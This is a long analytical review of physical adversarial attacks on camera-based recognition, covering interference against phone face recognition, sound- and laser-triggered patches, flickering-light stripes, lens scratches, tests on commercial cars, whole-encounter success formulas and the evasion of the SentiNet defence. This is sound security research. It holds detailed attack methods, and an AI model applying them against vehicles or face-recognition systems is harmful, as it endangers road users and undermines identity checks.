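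Later work weakened that reassurance. According to Fitzsimmons and Czajka, Zhang and colleagues produced rainbow-coloured artefacts on both CCD and CMOS cameras in 2025 without optimising the attack against a model. Some of the models they tested became more precise under attack.

The strongest results still came from CCDs. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that GhostShot, by Ren and colleagues, reduced detection scores by up to 71% on cameras without their housings. They also report that MagShadow, by Liu and colleagues, succeeded up to 99% of the time against four models in tests with five CCD cameras, where some attacks aimed to produce a particular wrong answer.

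### Face recognition under interference

Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested the front camera of an ordinary phone, which had a CMOS sensor, without opening or modifying the phone. They held a coil against the phone or within three centimetres of it while the camera filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen. The interference put vertical coloured lines across the picture. They found a suitable signal by trial on the phone itself and didn't optimise it against any face-recognition system.

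The table gives the share of comparisons in which each system, at its strictest setting, failed to match two pictures of the same person.

| System | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 5.2% | 7.6% |
| SFace | 6.1% | 8.1% |
| GhostFaceNet | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| buffalo_l and antelopev2 | 0% | 0% |
| VeriLook, a commercial product | 0% | 22.0% |
| DINOv3 | 0.7% | 100% |

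The 100% failure rate in the paper's abstract comes only from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, so it is weak evidence about systems trained to tell faces apart. The result for VeriLook is more worrying because VeriLook is a commercial face-recognition product. The researchers attribute the resistance of buffalo_l and antelopev2 to their training method, which separates identities more sharply. GhostFaceNet was trained with the same method but was not immune, which the researchers attribute to its much smaller size.

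The method of counting success also makes the attack look stronger. The reported success rates for the first three systems in the table are 56% to 58%, but the attack counts as successful on a person if that person's failure rate rises at all. The average failure rate for these systems rose by less than three percentage points.

They also report that VGG-Face, at its loosest setting, accepted 96% of the attacked identities as somebody else. That setting wrongly matches 5% of pairs of different people even without an attack. If those errors were independent, a person compared with 49 others would match at least one of them 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁹). The paper gives no corresponding rate for clean pictures, so the interference may have caused very little of the 96%.

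The test also differs from unlocking a phone. The researchers say they calculated the failure rates by comparing frames from the same video clip, while a phone compares a new picture with one it stored earlier. The stored picture would normally be free of interference, so matching could be harder on a phone than it was in the test.

### Where the attacker has to be

Unlike light, electromagnetic interference and sound don't need a clear line to the lens. Interference can pass through a plastic case, and sound can reach a camera from the side or from behind. But both weaken sharply with distance. An attacker close enough to hold a coil against a phone could just as easily cover the lens, unless the failure has to look accidental.

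All these attacks are dynamic. The traffic-light attack is also online when the attacker picks the laser's colour to suit the light that is showing. FLASH and the random interference on barcodes run the same way whatever the camera is facing, so the attacker doesn't have to track the scene but can't control which mistake results.

An investigator who finds stripes, smears or coloured lines in recorded video may first suspect a failing camera, since flickering lamps, a faulty stabiliser or a loose cable can cause similar effects.

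## Cases that cross the lines

Some of the researchers behind the acoustic attack Poltergeist combined a printed patch with sound aimed at a camera's stabiliser. Sound can blur the picture but can't add a shape to it, and a patch alone adds a shape but affects every car that passes. The combined attack is hard to place in a table that asks only whether a perturbation is on the object or at the sensor, and whether it is static or dynamic. Several other attacks also fit that table badly, for different reasons.

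### A patch that needs a blurred picture

*TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes a printed patch that has no effect in a sharp picture but fools a detector in a blurred one. The attacker leaves the patch at the roadside and directs ultrasound at the camera of one chosen car to blur its picture.

The researchers first measured the blur that sound could produce in the camera, because an attacker can't produce every kind, and then optimised the patch for it. For a patch that hides a stop sign, the main part of the objective is

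minimise E[ −log(1 − s_blurred) − λ · log(s_sharp) ]

Here s_blurred and s_sharp are the detector's scores for the stop sign in the blurred and sharp pictures, E averages over many scenes and views, and λ sets the weight of the sharp picture. Some invented scores show the effect of including both pictures.

| Patch | Score when blurred | Score when sharp | Total, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
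| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Patch A hides the sign better, and an attacker designing an ordinary patch would prefer it. But patch A would also hide the sign from cars that are not being targeted, so the optimiser selects patch B.

In simulation, Zhu and colleagues' patch succeeded in 88.4% of hiding attacks and 91.9% of appearing attacks, where success required the patch to work with the blur and do nothing without it. Activation depended strongly on the blur's direction and strength. In one test, strong blur at 45 degrees activated the patch in 97% of cases, compared with 0% for equally strong blur at right angles to it and 5% for blur of half the strength.

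They then mounted a phone on a small autonomous vehicle and drove it towards the patches at 5 km/h. For each clip of about 300 frames, they reported the best success rate over any 150 consecutive frames, which leaves out the parts of the drive where the attack was weakest. On the detectors used to design the attack, this rate was 100% for hiding attacks and 86.4% for appearing attacks. The attack needs both the patch and the sound. With similar sound but no patch on the stop sign, the rate was only 3.3%. Without the sound, the patches took effect in about 2% of frames or fewer, on average, across different speeds and road surfaces.

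The attack also requires the attacker to be close. With the sound source seven metres away, the best success rate over 50 frames fell to 70% for hiding attacks and 48% for appearing attacks. The tests used phone cameras, so they don't show whether the attack works on cameras made for cars.

### The same idea with a laser

*L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a laser instead of sound. Because the camera reads out its image row by row, the laser can put a coloured stripe across the picture. The patch is meant to work only when the stripe covers it.

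A laser stripe varies more than blur does, because its brightness depends on distance, angle and daylight. The researchers therefore optimised the patch and the stripe in turn, improving the patch for a range of stripes and then searching for the stripes that worked best with it. They also based their simulated stripes on real ones, since light scattering inside the lens leaves irregular noise that a simple model leaves out. In simulation, TPatch's method, which optimises only the patch, succeeded in 15.2% of cases with these stripes. Optimising both raised the rate to 41.8%, and using realistic stripes raised it to 94.4%.

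In physical tests with a stationary camera, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 88.4% for appearing attacks, but this includes trials with the laser off, which counted as successes if nothing happened. With the laser on, the average is about 79%, and the rates range from 23.3% to 100% depending on the camera and the detector.

The L-HAWK abstract compares a success rate of 91.9% at 50 metres with TPatch's 59% at seven metres, the longest range in the TPatch tests. At five metres, TPatch averaged 99%. The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car. L-HAWK's patch had practically no effect on a stationary camera more than 12 metres away, where it was only about 31 pixels wide. L-HAWK's real advantage is that the attacker can stand much farther from the car.

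The attacks succeeded less often at higher speeds because the laser was harder to keep on the camera. Between 10 and 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100% to 84% of frames for hiding attacks and from 85.3% to 52% for appearing attacks. The laser alone may explain part of the hiding results, since a green stripe wipes out much of a stop sign's red. The appearing attacks are better evidence that the patch contributes, because a plain stripe doesn't look like a stop sign.

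Both attacks can reasonably be called static, because the print carries the optimised pattern, the attacker can't alter it, and it stays at the roadside as evidence. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* accordingly describes TPatch as a form of patch. The attacks can also be called dynamic, because the attacker chooses the victim and the moment, which is the main reason to want a dynamic attack.

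The second view fits the definitions better. A perturbation is the whole deliberate change to the recorded image, here a print plus a blur or stripe. The attacker can switch part of it while the camera runs, so the attack is dynamic, even though the print alone is static. By the same reasoning, it is both object-level and sensor-level.

Han, Ling and colleagues describe SwitchPatch as a static patch whose outcome the attacker can control, so that one print can serve different goals as traffic changes. The attack is therefore dynamic even though the print is static.

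### Stripes that are never on the sign

*Invisible Perturbations* used a flickering lamp to put stripes across the image of an object. The paper describes this as an attack on the object's appearance and contrasts it with stickers on a lens. The attacker controls only the lighting, and the stripes disappear from the picture when the camera turns away.

The object itself never has stripes on it, because the lamp lights it in a single colour at any instant. The stripes form during readout and depend on the camera's exposure. Suppose the lamp is repeatedly on for two milliseconds and off for two.

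| Exposure of each row | Share of the exposure with the lamp on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 0% to 100%, depending on the row | Strong stripes |
| 3 ms | 33% to 67% | Weaker stripes |
| 4 ms | 50% for every row | No stripes |

In experiments, a classifier gave the attacker's label in about 94% of cases at exposures of 1/750 of a second or shorter, and the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. Across varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of pictures at 1/2000 of a second and 72% at 1/750. The choice of label was limited because translucent stripes can't imitate most objects. In simulation, the success rate ranged from 99% for getting the mug labelled as perfume to 35% for getting a rifle labelled as binoculars.

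Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the attack outdoors, lighting a stop sign as a car drove towards it. The sign grows in the camera's image and moves to different rows. At 10 metres it is two and a half times as tall as at 25, so the light sequence that puts stripes across it has to last about two and a half times as long.

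GhostStripe tracks the car from the roadside, calculates which image rows the sign will occupy, and stretches a prepared light sequence to fit. It also matches the camera's frame rate so that the stripes don't drift. The attack is online because the light depends on the camera's view at that moment. In the basic version, the attacker can't control the height of the stripes and so can't choose which wrong label the sign gets. A second version allows this, but it needs a sensor clipped to the power cable of the car's camera to detect when each frame begins.

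The table gives average results in daytime at about 10 km/h, for patterns designed with full knowledge of the classifier.

| Version | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with one particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, no access to the car | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe, with the sensor on the car | Not compared here | 83.2% |

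The 94% in the abstract comes from the best run. The last column matters because a car that classifies a sign differently from frame to frame may detect that something is wrong. Guo and colleagues also found that results varied with the sign. Against a yield sign, the basic version caused errors in 54.8% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and in none when the attacker could see only its outputs.

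GhostStripe strengthens the argument for classifying this as an attack at the camera, because the researchers tune the light to one camera's frame rate and position. However, untimed flicker still caused errors in more than half of the frames, so a second car passing the same sign could also misread it, even though the light isn't tuned to its camera. The attacker changes the light on the object and the camera turns that change into a pattern, so a single label for location leaves out one of these facts.

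### Patterns that headlights or the sun switch on

Retroreflective sheeting, which makes road signs bright at night, sends light back towards its source. A patch made from it could look unremarkable by day and stand out in a car's camera images after dark, because the camera sits close to the car's headlights. Someone on the pavement would see much less of the returned light.

The patch would probably also fade as the car came close, unlike an ordinary sticker, because retroreflective materials return most of their light within a narrow cone around the direction it came from. If the camera is 0.6 metres above the headlights, the angle between them, as seen from the patch, grows from 0.7 degrees at 50 metres to 3.4 degrees at 10 metres.

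A pattern that appears at night, when the victim's own headlights trigger it, and vanishes in the morning is a static, triggered perturbation. It isn't dynamic because the attacker can't switch it on, keep it off for other cars or change its shape.

An attacker can cast a shadow on part of a sign by blocking sunlight, without leaving any material on the sign. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, Wei et al. group a shadow attack with projectors and other light-based methods, which they place between the object and the camera. He et al., however, count engineered shadows among attacks on the scene.

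The second choice is more useful, because a shadow changes the light that reaches one surface, and every camera facing that surface records the change. In the equation for a pixel, a shadow reduces L, the ordinary light on the scene, whereas a projector adds P. Bright daylight therefore helps a shadow attack and hinders a projector. If the rest of the sky still gives a shaded area a fifth of the full light, the contrast at noon is five to one, while a projector's pattern would be too faint to matter. A shadow attack can't be used under thick cloud, because objects cast no shadow.

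A shadow cast by a handheld board is a dynamic perturbation. A board fixed to a post is harder to classify, because the attacker leaves it in place but its shadow moves with the sun. The sun moves 15 degrees an hour, so the shadow of a board one metre in front of a sign can shift by about 27 cm in that time, more than a third of the width of a 75 cm sign. Nobody controls this change while the camera runs, so a static attacker would have to predict it and design for a particular time of day.

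The lens scratches in SLASH, which turn headlights into streaks, are even harder to classify. They might not count as static because the streaks come and go with the headlights, so anyone looking for a fixed blemish in the recorded video may not find one.

He et al., however, assume that the attacker leaves after making the scratch and can't adjust it, so the same scratch has to work for the whole sequence of frames, as a patch on a wall does. This makes the attack static, because the term describes what the attacker can do and not how steady the image looks. A sticker on a sign also looks darker in the image at dusk, but that doesn't make it dynamic.

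### When light only ruins the picture

FLASH, the pulsed light that corrupts high-dynamic-range images, may not count as an adversarial example. Domeke and colleagues call it a camera-output attack and didn't optimise it against any vision model.

The usual definition of an adversarial attack doesn't require optimisation. Wei and colleagues define an attack by its result, as a change to the input that misleads a model into a wrong prediction, regardless of how the attacker found the change. The phantom pedestrians and stop signs projected in front of cars involved no optimisation, and surveys of physical attacks would be less useful without these attacks.

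A lens cap would then qualify as an adversarial example. Adversarial examples attracted interest because models fail on pictures that still contain the right answer, and a black frame doesn't contain it. A practical test is whether a person could still read the recorded picture correctly. A person could probably read a picture in which a detector misses a car behind thin stripes, but nobody could find a traffic cone in a completely dark frame. The test isn't perfect, because a person shown a single frame might also mistake a good phantom for a real object.

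FLASH's darkest frames fail this test and are better described as sabotage of the camera. Its milder frames might pass, but the experiments mostly measured brightness and contrast rather than a model's mistakes. FLASH is a physical attack on a camera, but nobody has yet shown that it produces adversarial examples in the narrower sense.

### Four questions behind the two

He et al. needed more than two properties to explain how SLASH differed from earlier work. In their comparison, "passive" means the attacker does nothing after installation, and "trigger" means the attack works only under certain conditions.

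| Attack | Camera-side | Passive | Trigger | Persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or poster in the scene | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Laser or projector | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sticker or extra lens on the camera | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SLASH | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Separating "passive" from "trigger" is a real improvement because it gives the scratch its own place. But lasers and scratches both get a "yes" for "trigger", although the attacker fires the laser and a passing driver's headlights trigger the scratch. "Camera-side" also refers only to where the attacker puts something, so a laser shone into the lens gets a "no" even if the stripe forms inside the camera. TPatch would need two rows, one for the print and one for the sound.

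These attacks differ in where the attacker introduces the change, where its effect arises, who controls the timing, and whether the perturbation stays with an object, a place or a camera. The difference between staying with an object and staying with a place matters when the object can move. A sticker on a van travels with the van, while a projector aimed at a parking space lights whatever parks there.

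| Attack | Change introduced | Effect arises | Timing controlled by | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | On the sign | At the sign | Nobody, always present | Object |
| TPatch | Print in the scene, sound at the camera | In the stabiliser | Attacker | Object, for one camera |
| L-HAWK | Print in the scene, laser into the lens | In the row readout | Attacker | Object, for one camera |
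| Flickering light on a sign | In the light on the sign | In the row readout | Attacker | Place |
| Retroreflective patch | On the object | At the object | Victim's headlights | Object |
| Shadow | In the light on the object | At the object | Attacker or the sun | Place |
| SLASH | On the lens or its cover | In the optics | Headlights and bright reflections | Camera |
| FLASH | In the light entering the lens | In the merging of exposures | Attacker | Place |

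A sticker on a sign and a sticker on a lens both fit easily into the two-way table, because each takes effect where it is placed and stays fixed over time. An attack is harder to classify when the change is made in one place and takes effect in another.

TPatch and a retroreflective patch are both inactive most of the time, but an attacker can use TPatch against a single car, while the retroreflective patch affects any suitable camera on a car whose headlights shine on it. A scratch on the camera and a retroreflective patch both depend on headlights and need nobody present. The patch works only where someone has put it, but the scratch can affect the camera on any road the car travels.

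None of the four questions covers everything the attacker needs access to. The more precise version of GhostStripe perturbs only the light on the sign, but it also uses a clip-on sensor to detect when the camera's frames begin. The attacker therefore needs physical access to the car, as someone scratching the lens does.

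## What each class achieves over a whole encounter

A changing attack at the camera seems to combine the strengths of the other classes. It moves with the camera, it can adapt its pattern to each object, and the attacker can switch it off between objects. Han and colleagues argue similarly for EvilEye, their transparent display in front of the lens. But most of the supporting evidence is measured frame by frame, and a car that detects a stop sign in only one frame out of ten may still stop.

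### Following, adapting and switching off

Among the attacks described so far, only a device fixed to the camera has all three advantages.

| Attack | Follows the camera | Suits each object | Can be switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display fixed to the camera | Yes | Yes, if it has the right information | Yes |
| Light or sound aimed at the camera | Only while the attacker keeps it on target | Sometimes | Yes |
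| Sticker on the lens | Yes | No, one pattern for all | No |
| Projector aimed at a sign | No | Yes, made for that sign | Yes |
| Sticker on a sign | No | Yes, made for that sign | No |

An attack follows the camera if the perturbation is at the sensor, so a lens sticker does this as well as a display. Following the camera helps only an attacker who is targeting one victim. Someone who wants a crash at a particular junction, whoever is in it, would do better with a sticker on the sign, which every passing camera records. A display also covers only one lens, and Han and colleagues leave attacks on systems with several cameras to future work.

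Adapting the pattern to each object gives an attack at the sensor an advantage over a fixed sticker on the lens, which has to use one pattern for every sign. It does not give the same advantage over a sticker on a stop sign, which is already made for that sign and stays on it.

Switching the display off makes an attack harder to notice, but no more likely to succeed. To hide a sign, the attacker has to keep the display on for as long as the camera could detect the sign, so they can turn the display off only between signs.

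### One pattern for each sign, or one for all

Han and colleagues tested how much adapting the attack helps on 1,000 simulated routes. They drew the routes at random from a map of real traffic signs, with about 100 signs on each route. For the changing attack, they optimised a separate pattern for each type of sign and used it whenever the route reached a sign of that type. For the fixed attack, they ran the same optimisation on pictures of all the types together to get a single pattern for the whole route. They averaged the success rate over the signs on each route and over all the routes.

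The changing attack reportedly did significantly better, but the results appear only in a chart, with no numbers in the text. The size of the improvement would matter more than its direction, which is unsurprising, because the gain must be large enough to justify using a powered device that is easier to find than a sticker.

Han and colleagues claim that EvilEye has the advantage of not requiring the attacker to know beforehand when or where an object will come into view. In the simulation, however, the device could always identify the next sign from the car's GPS position and a map.

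Small errors in position could matter a great deal. Suppose the camera can read a sign from 50 metres, but the device's position is off by 15 metres, so the right pattern comes on when the sign is 35 metres away. At 30 miles per hour, the camera will already have had a clear view of the sign for 1.1 seconds. The attacker could switch each pattern on early, but where signs are close together, that means dropping the previous pattern too soon. Two signs in view at once cause a similar problem, because the display can show the best pattern for only one of them.

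An average over all signs also favours the changing attack if the attacker cares about only a few of them. A fixed pattern made just for stop signs could work as well on them as the one EvilEye uses for them, and its failure on parking signs would not matter to the attacker.

### Four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how fixed patterns perform against commercial systems. They tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, and only two of their 30 combinations worked, the overall success rate of 6.67% mentioned earlier.

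Each car travelled at 5 miles per hour across the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, with stickers from three published hiding attacks (RP2 and the later SIB and FTE). Each sticker was designed on two detectors, and each test was repeated three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

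| Car | Sign | Car stores detections | Combinations in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Both successful attacks, one from RP2 and one from SIB, worked in all three runs. Each failed in all three when it was designed with the other detector. FTE had the highest transfer rate in its own paper, at 89.8%, and had fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten combinations here. Success against one car is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

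Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because none of the original teams had released its code. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals on the original models, or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. The small number of runs is a larger concern. Even an attack that worked 63% of the time would fail three times in a row in 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues reply that the outcome never varied between runs of the same test, so they doubt a few more runs would have changed it.

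The 6.67% applies only to printed hiding attacks. They didn't try projectors, displays or appearing attacks on the cars.

### Signs that the car has already detected

To find out why the attacks failed so often, Wang and colleagues put a normal sign in view of each parked car for one or three seconds, then removed it. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present after a minute. Ordinary tracking software, which links an object's positions from frame to frame, typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

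The design makes sense for the driver. All three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only once they were passing the sign, so they had to store it until then. Because the car stores what it reads, a single clear view of about a second can undo the rest of an attack meant to hide a sign. EvilEye's late pattern in the example above would leave the camera such a view.

Stored detections can't explain every failed attack. C1 stored none and still resisted all six attacks, while both successful attacks were against C2, which did store them. C1 may have used a model that the stickers didn't fool. Wang and colleagues call storage only one potential major factor.

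### Twenty chances to detect a sign

Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and an attack's success at each chance is independent of the others. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance hides the sign for the whole approach in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of encounters. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance succeeds at least once in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of encounters.

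| Chances to detect the sign | Hiding, 90% at each | Appearing, 10% at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

To hide the sign in half of all encounters, the attack would need a 96.6% success rate at each of the 20 chances. An appearing attack would need a success rate of only 3.4%.

In practice, successes and failures come in runs. If the 20 chances fell into four groups of five, with the same outcome throughout each group, the hiding rate would be 66% and the appearing rate 34%. Appearing attacks then have less of an advantage, and the weaker attack no longer succeeds more often.

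Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures of success over a whole encounter. They divide the approach into n equal stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in each one, f₁ to fₙ for hiding and g₁ to gₙ for appearing. Then

hiding = f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)

appearing = 1 − (1 − g₁)^(m/n) × (1 − g₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − gₙ)^(m/n)

m = d ÷ (v · t)

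Here m is the number of chances, d is the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the shortest time the system needs to detect and store a sign. A car that detects a sign from 30 metres, travels at 30 miles per hour and needs 0.11 seconds to store it has about 20 chances. Wang and colleagues prove that if hiding and appearing attacks have equal success rates in every stretch, the hiding attack's success rate over the whole encounter is never higher than the appearing attack's.

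The result depends heavily on t, which outsiders don't know. For RP2, whose weak point was between 5 and 10 metres, the formula gives a hiding rate at 30 miles per hour of 15% if the system needs one second to store a sign, and 2.3% if it needs half a second. Wang and colleagues' figure of 6.6% for RP2 is an average over three speeds and 20 values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, so it is an estimate, not a measured rate.

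Speed also matters, because a slower car has more chances to detect the sign. Under the formula, RP2 has practically no chance of hiding it at 5 miles per hour. The slow driving on the car park roof may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

Measuring success over a whole encounter instead of per frame can reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB's hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing version on a known model, but the appearing version did better over a whole encounter.

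| SIB tested on | Hiding, share of frames | Hiding, whole encounter | Appearing, whole encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used in the design | 87.1% | 45.1% | 87.6% |
| Six other models, on average | 38.9% | 12.4% | 64.2% |

### What this means for brief and fixed attacks

A brief attack can be enough to make a sign appear, as the half-second phantom stop sign showed. Hiding a sign is harder, because the camera gets a clear view of it if the light comes on late, goes off early or slips off the lens for a moment. The laser attack L-HAWK kept a stop sign hidden in 84% of frames from a car moving at 50 km/h. If the camera had 20 independent chances to detect the sign, the probability of hiding it every time would be only 3%. EvilEye doesn't need to be aimed, but its success rate of 92.7% at 1,500 lux would fall to 22% by the same calculation. In dimmer light it fooled the same classifier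 in every frame, so by this calculation extra chances would not lower its success rate.

A fixed pattern on a sign has no delay, but it fails at some distances. A changing pattern could help if the attacker changed it with distance instead of with the type of sign. Suppose a second pattern raised RP2's success rate between 5 and 10 metres from 10% to 90%. The average over all frames would rise from 57% to 70%, but the rate for the whole encounter, with a storage time of one second, would rise from 15% to 35%. This would be the strongest reason to prefer a changing attack for hiding, though EvilEye doesn't work this way.

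Making an appearing attack work at every distance adds little to its success over a whole encounter. Wang and colleagues tested a printed design that nests a short-range pattern inside a long-range one. It raised the average per-frame success rate from below 70% to above 80%, but the success rate over a whole encounter rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

A fixed print can therefore be enough to make a false sign appear, and a test on two commercial cars supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that an attack called DiffSign made a 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign appear on the car's display with a 97% success rate. The researchers drove past each sign ten times on a sunny afternoon and cleared the car's stored detections between runs so that one success couldn't count twice. Two cars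 are a small sample, but the success rate is higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as the calculation predicts.

Whether an attack hides a sign or creates one therefore seems to matter more than whether it is fixed or changing. A changing attack at the camera may be the best way to hide many different signs from one car, but finding out would require tests that cover the car's whole approach to a sign, with a working second sensor and a detector that stores what it finds.

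### Changing one speed limit into another

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) had a much higher success rate than Wang and colleagues in an earlier test on a real car. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, they printed altered speed-limit signs that a person could still read correctly, then drove a production car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

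The 40% success rate applies to carefully selected signs. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of their designs to work on a system they couldn't inspect, so they first displayed about 1,500 designs on a television and photographed the screen from various positions. They kept roughly 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of the positions, then hand-picked which ones to print. If they printed 30 signs, for example, 40% would be 12 signs, or less than 1% of the original designs, although some of the rejected designs might also have worked.

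The two studies also count success differently. When the car didn't react to a sign at all, Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a reasonable response. Wang and colleagues would have recorded a successful hiding attack. Some of the signs Morgulis and colleagues tested unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute, and they counted this as a success.

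Changing one speed limit into another falls outside the hiding and appearing classes, and its success over an encounter depends on how the car handles conflicting detections. Wang and colleagues point out that if a later detection replaces an earlier one, the last stretch before the sign decides the outcome. If the car keeps its first detection, the farthest stretch decides it. Either way, the attacker has to fool the car during only one part of the approach, which may partly explain why the printed signs worked so consistently.

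### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

Whether a sign appears on the dashboard doesn't establish whether the car would crash. Wang and colleagues count a hiding attack on a stop sign as a failure if the sign appears before the car passes it, but such an attack could delay detection enough to make an automated car overshoot the line. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that first detects the sign 15 metres away has to brake hard, at 6 metres per second squared, to stop in time. At 10 metres, it has to brake at 9 metres per second squared, which is about the limit on a dry road.

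*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by some of the same researchers, looked for such consequences directly. It tested representative earlier hiding attacks in a closed loop, where the vehicle's movements determine what its camera records next, and none caused a collision or a traffic violation. The researchers then designed their own attack around the behaviour of the whole vehicle and report significantly better results. The earlier attacks thus failed because of the objective their designers chose, not because their patterns were fixed.

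Fixed patches can also stop a simulated car. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested patches in the driving simulator CARLA against three complete driving programs: TCP, NEAT and Rails. They knew each program's vision model but not the software around it. Their patches made all three programs stop the car, while a patch of random noise, tested only on TCP, had no effect. Stopping is an easy goal for a fixed patch because a stopped car keeps the same view of it. The researchers also made the attack easier by switching off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which would have bleached its colours in daylight.

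Changing the car's steering was much harder. Wong and colleagues designed patches to send the car into the opposite lane on a straight road, or straight ahead where it should turn right. The patches changed the direction that TCP's and NEAT's vision models predicted, but the cars stayed on course. Both programs compare the predicted path with the next point on their GPS route and steer towards that point if the two differ too much. With this rule disabled, the attack on TCP worked. NEAT still turned correctly, probably because of the controller that converts its planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

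Attacks at the camera can do more damage in simulation, but the evidence is uneven. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) also used CARLA, and tested two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser. It digitally added the kind of blur that sound causes in a stabilised camera and left the other sensors alone. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation.

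| Blurred frames | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th, about twice a second | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Interfuser scored low without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues say it resisted the attacks better because its safety controller restricts what the vehicle may do.

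Simulated electromagnetic interference produced much less regular results. At the strongest setting, Transfuser scored 0.3 when every frame was affected, 100 when every fourth frame was and 21.6 when every eleventh was. Interfuser did better under attack than without one in three of nine settings. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the distortion covers something important. The scoring adds to the scatter, because one collision with another vehicle cuts a perfect score to 60. All the results come from one route of 1,130 metres.

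These results support the claim that an attack at the camera can cause harm without affecting every frame. They don't show that a short attack is enough, because even the sparsest blur continued for the whole drive. The simulation also altered the images from all the car's cameras at once, which would be hard to do with a loudspeaker or a single lens display. There is even less evidence from real vehicles. In the test of the pulsed-light attack FLASH on OpenPilot, the vehicle was parked.

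### Use outside research

Researchers ran all of these tests themselves. Han and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Morgulis and colleagues describe no case of such an attack on a stranger's car or camera. They can't rule out that one has happened, because they did not search accident or police records.

A real case might also be hard to recognise. If a phantom made a car brake and the car saved no video, the only sign of the attack would be braking for no visible reason, which cars sometimes do without an attacker.

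## Defences that examine the image

A defender who can change only the software can check each recorded image for signs of an attack, alter it before the model classifies it, or train the model to withstand attacks. Every such defence assumes something about the perturbation, such as that it is small or that it depends on exact pixel values. Most were designed to counter stickers, and attacks that use light often violate their assumptions.

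The meaning of a test result also depends on what the attacker knew about the defence. A defence that fails against a pattern designed without it in mind is inadequate, but one that stops such a pattern may still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

### A small region that decides the answer

SentiNet, which Chou and colleagues designed to detect physical attacks, assumes that a small region of the image dominates the model's decision. A printed patch usually has to do this, because it covers only part of an object and must outweigh the rest. As Lovisotto and colleagues describe it, the test has three steps:

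- Find the region that most influenced the model's decision.
- Paste that region onto a set of clean images and count how often the model switches to the suspect label.
- Fill the same region of the clean images with a meaningless pattern, such as a checkerboard, and measure the model's confidence.

The second step alone would raise false alarms, because a real stop sign pasted over other pictures also makes the model classify them as "stop". But the sign hides much of the picture beneath it, so the model's confidence drops when a checkerboard fills the same space. A patch changes the label while hiding very little. Some invented values show the difference.

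| Region cut from the image | Clean images that take its label | Confidence with a checkerboard instead |
|---|---|---|
| Face of a real stop sign | 80% | 0.40 |
| Small adversarial patch | 90% | 0.90 |
| Strongest part of a projected pattern | 10% | 0.85 |

SentiNet fits a boundary to the values it gets from clean images and flags any image whose values fall beyond it, so it needs no examples of attacks. It would flag the patch in the second row but not the projection in the third. Projected light covers the whole sign and each part contributes a little to the attack, so the region that SentiNet cuts out contains only a fraction of the pattern.

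Lovisotto and colleagues found that their projector attack, SLAP, evaded SentiNet in over 95% of frames on average, and in 93% to 100% at each light level. They had to replace SentiNet's method of finding the influential region because it divided the small sign images into only 4 by 4 blocks. A frame that evades SentiNet doesn't always fool the classifier. At 600 lux, SentiNet missed the projection in 95% of frames with the German sign classifier, but the projection hid the sign from that classifier in only about 13%.

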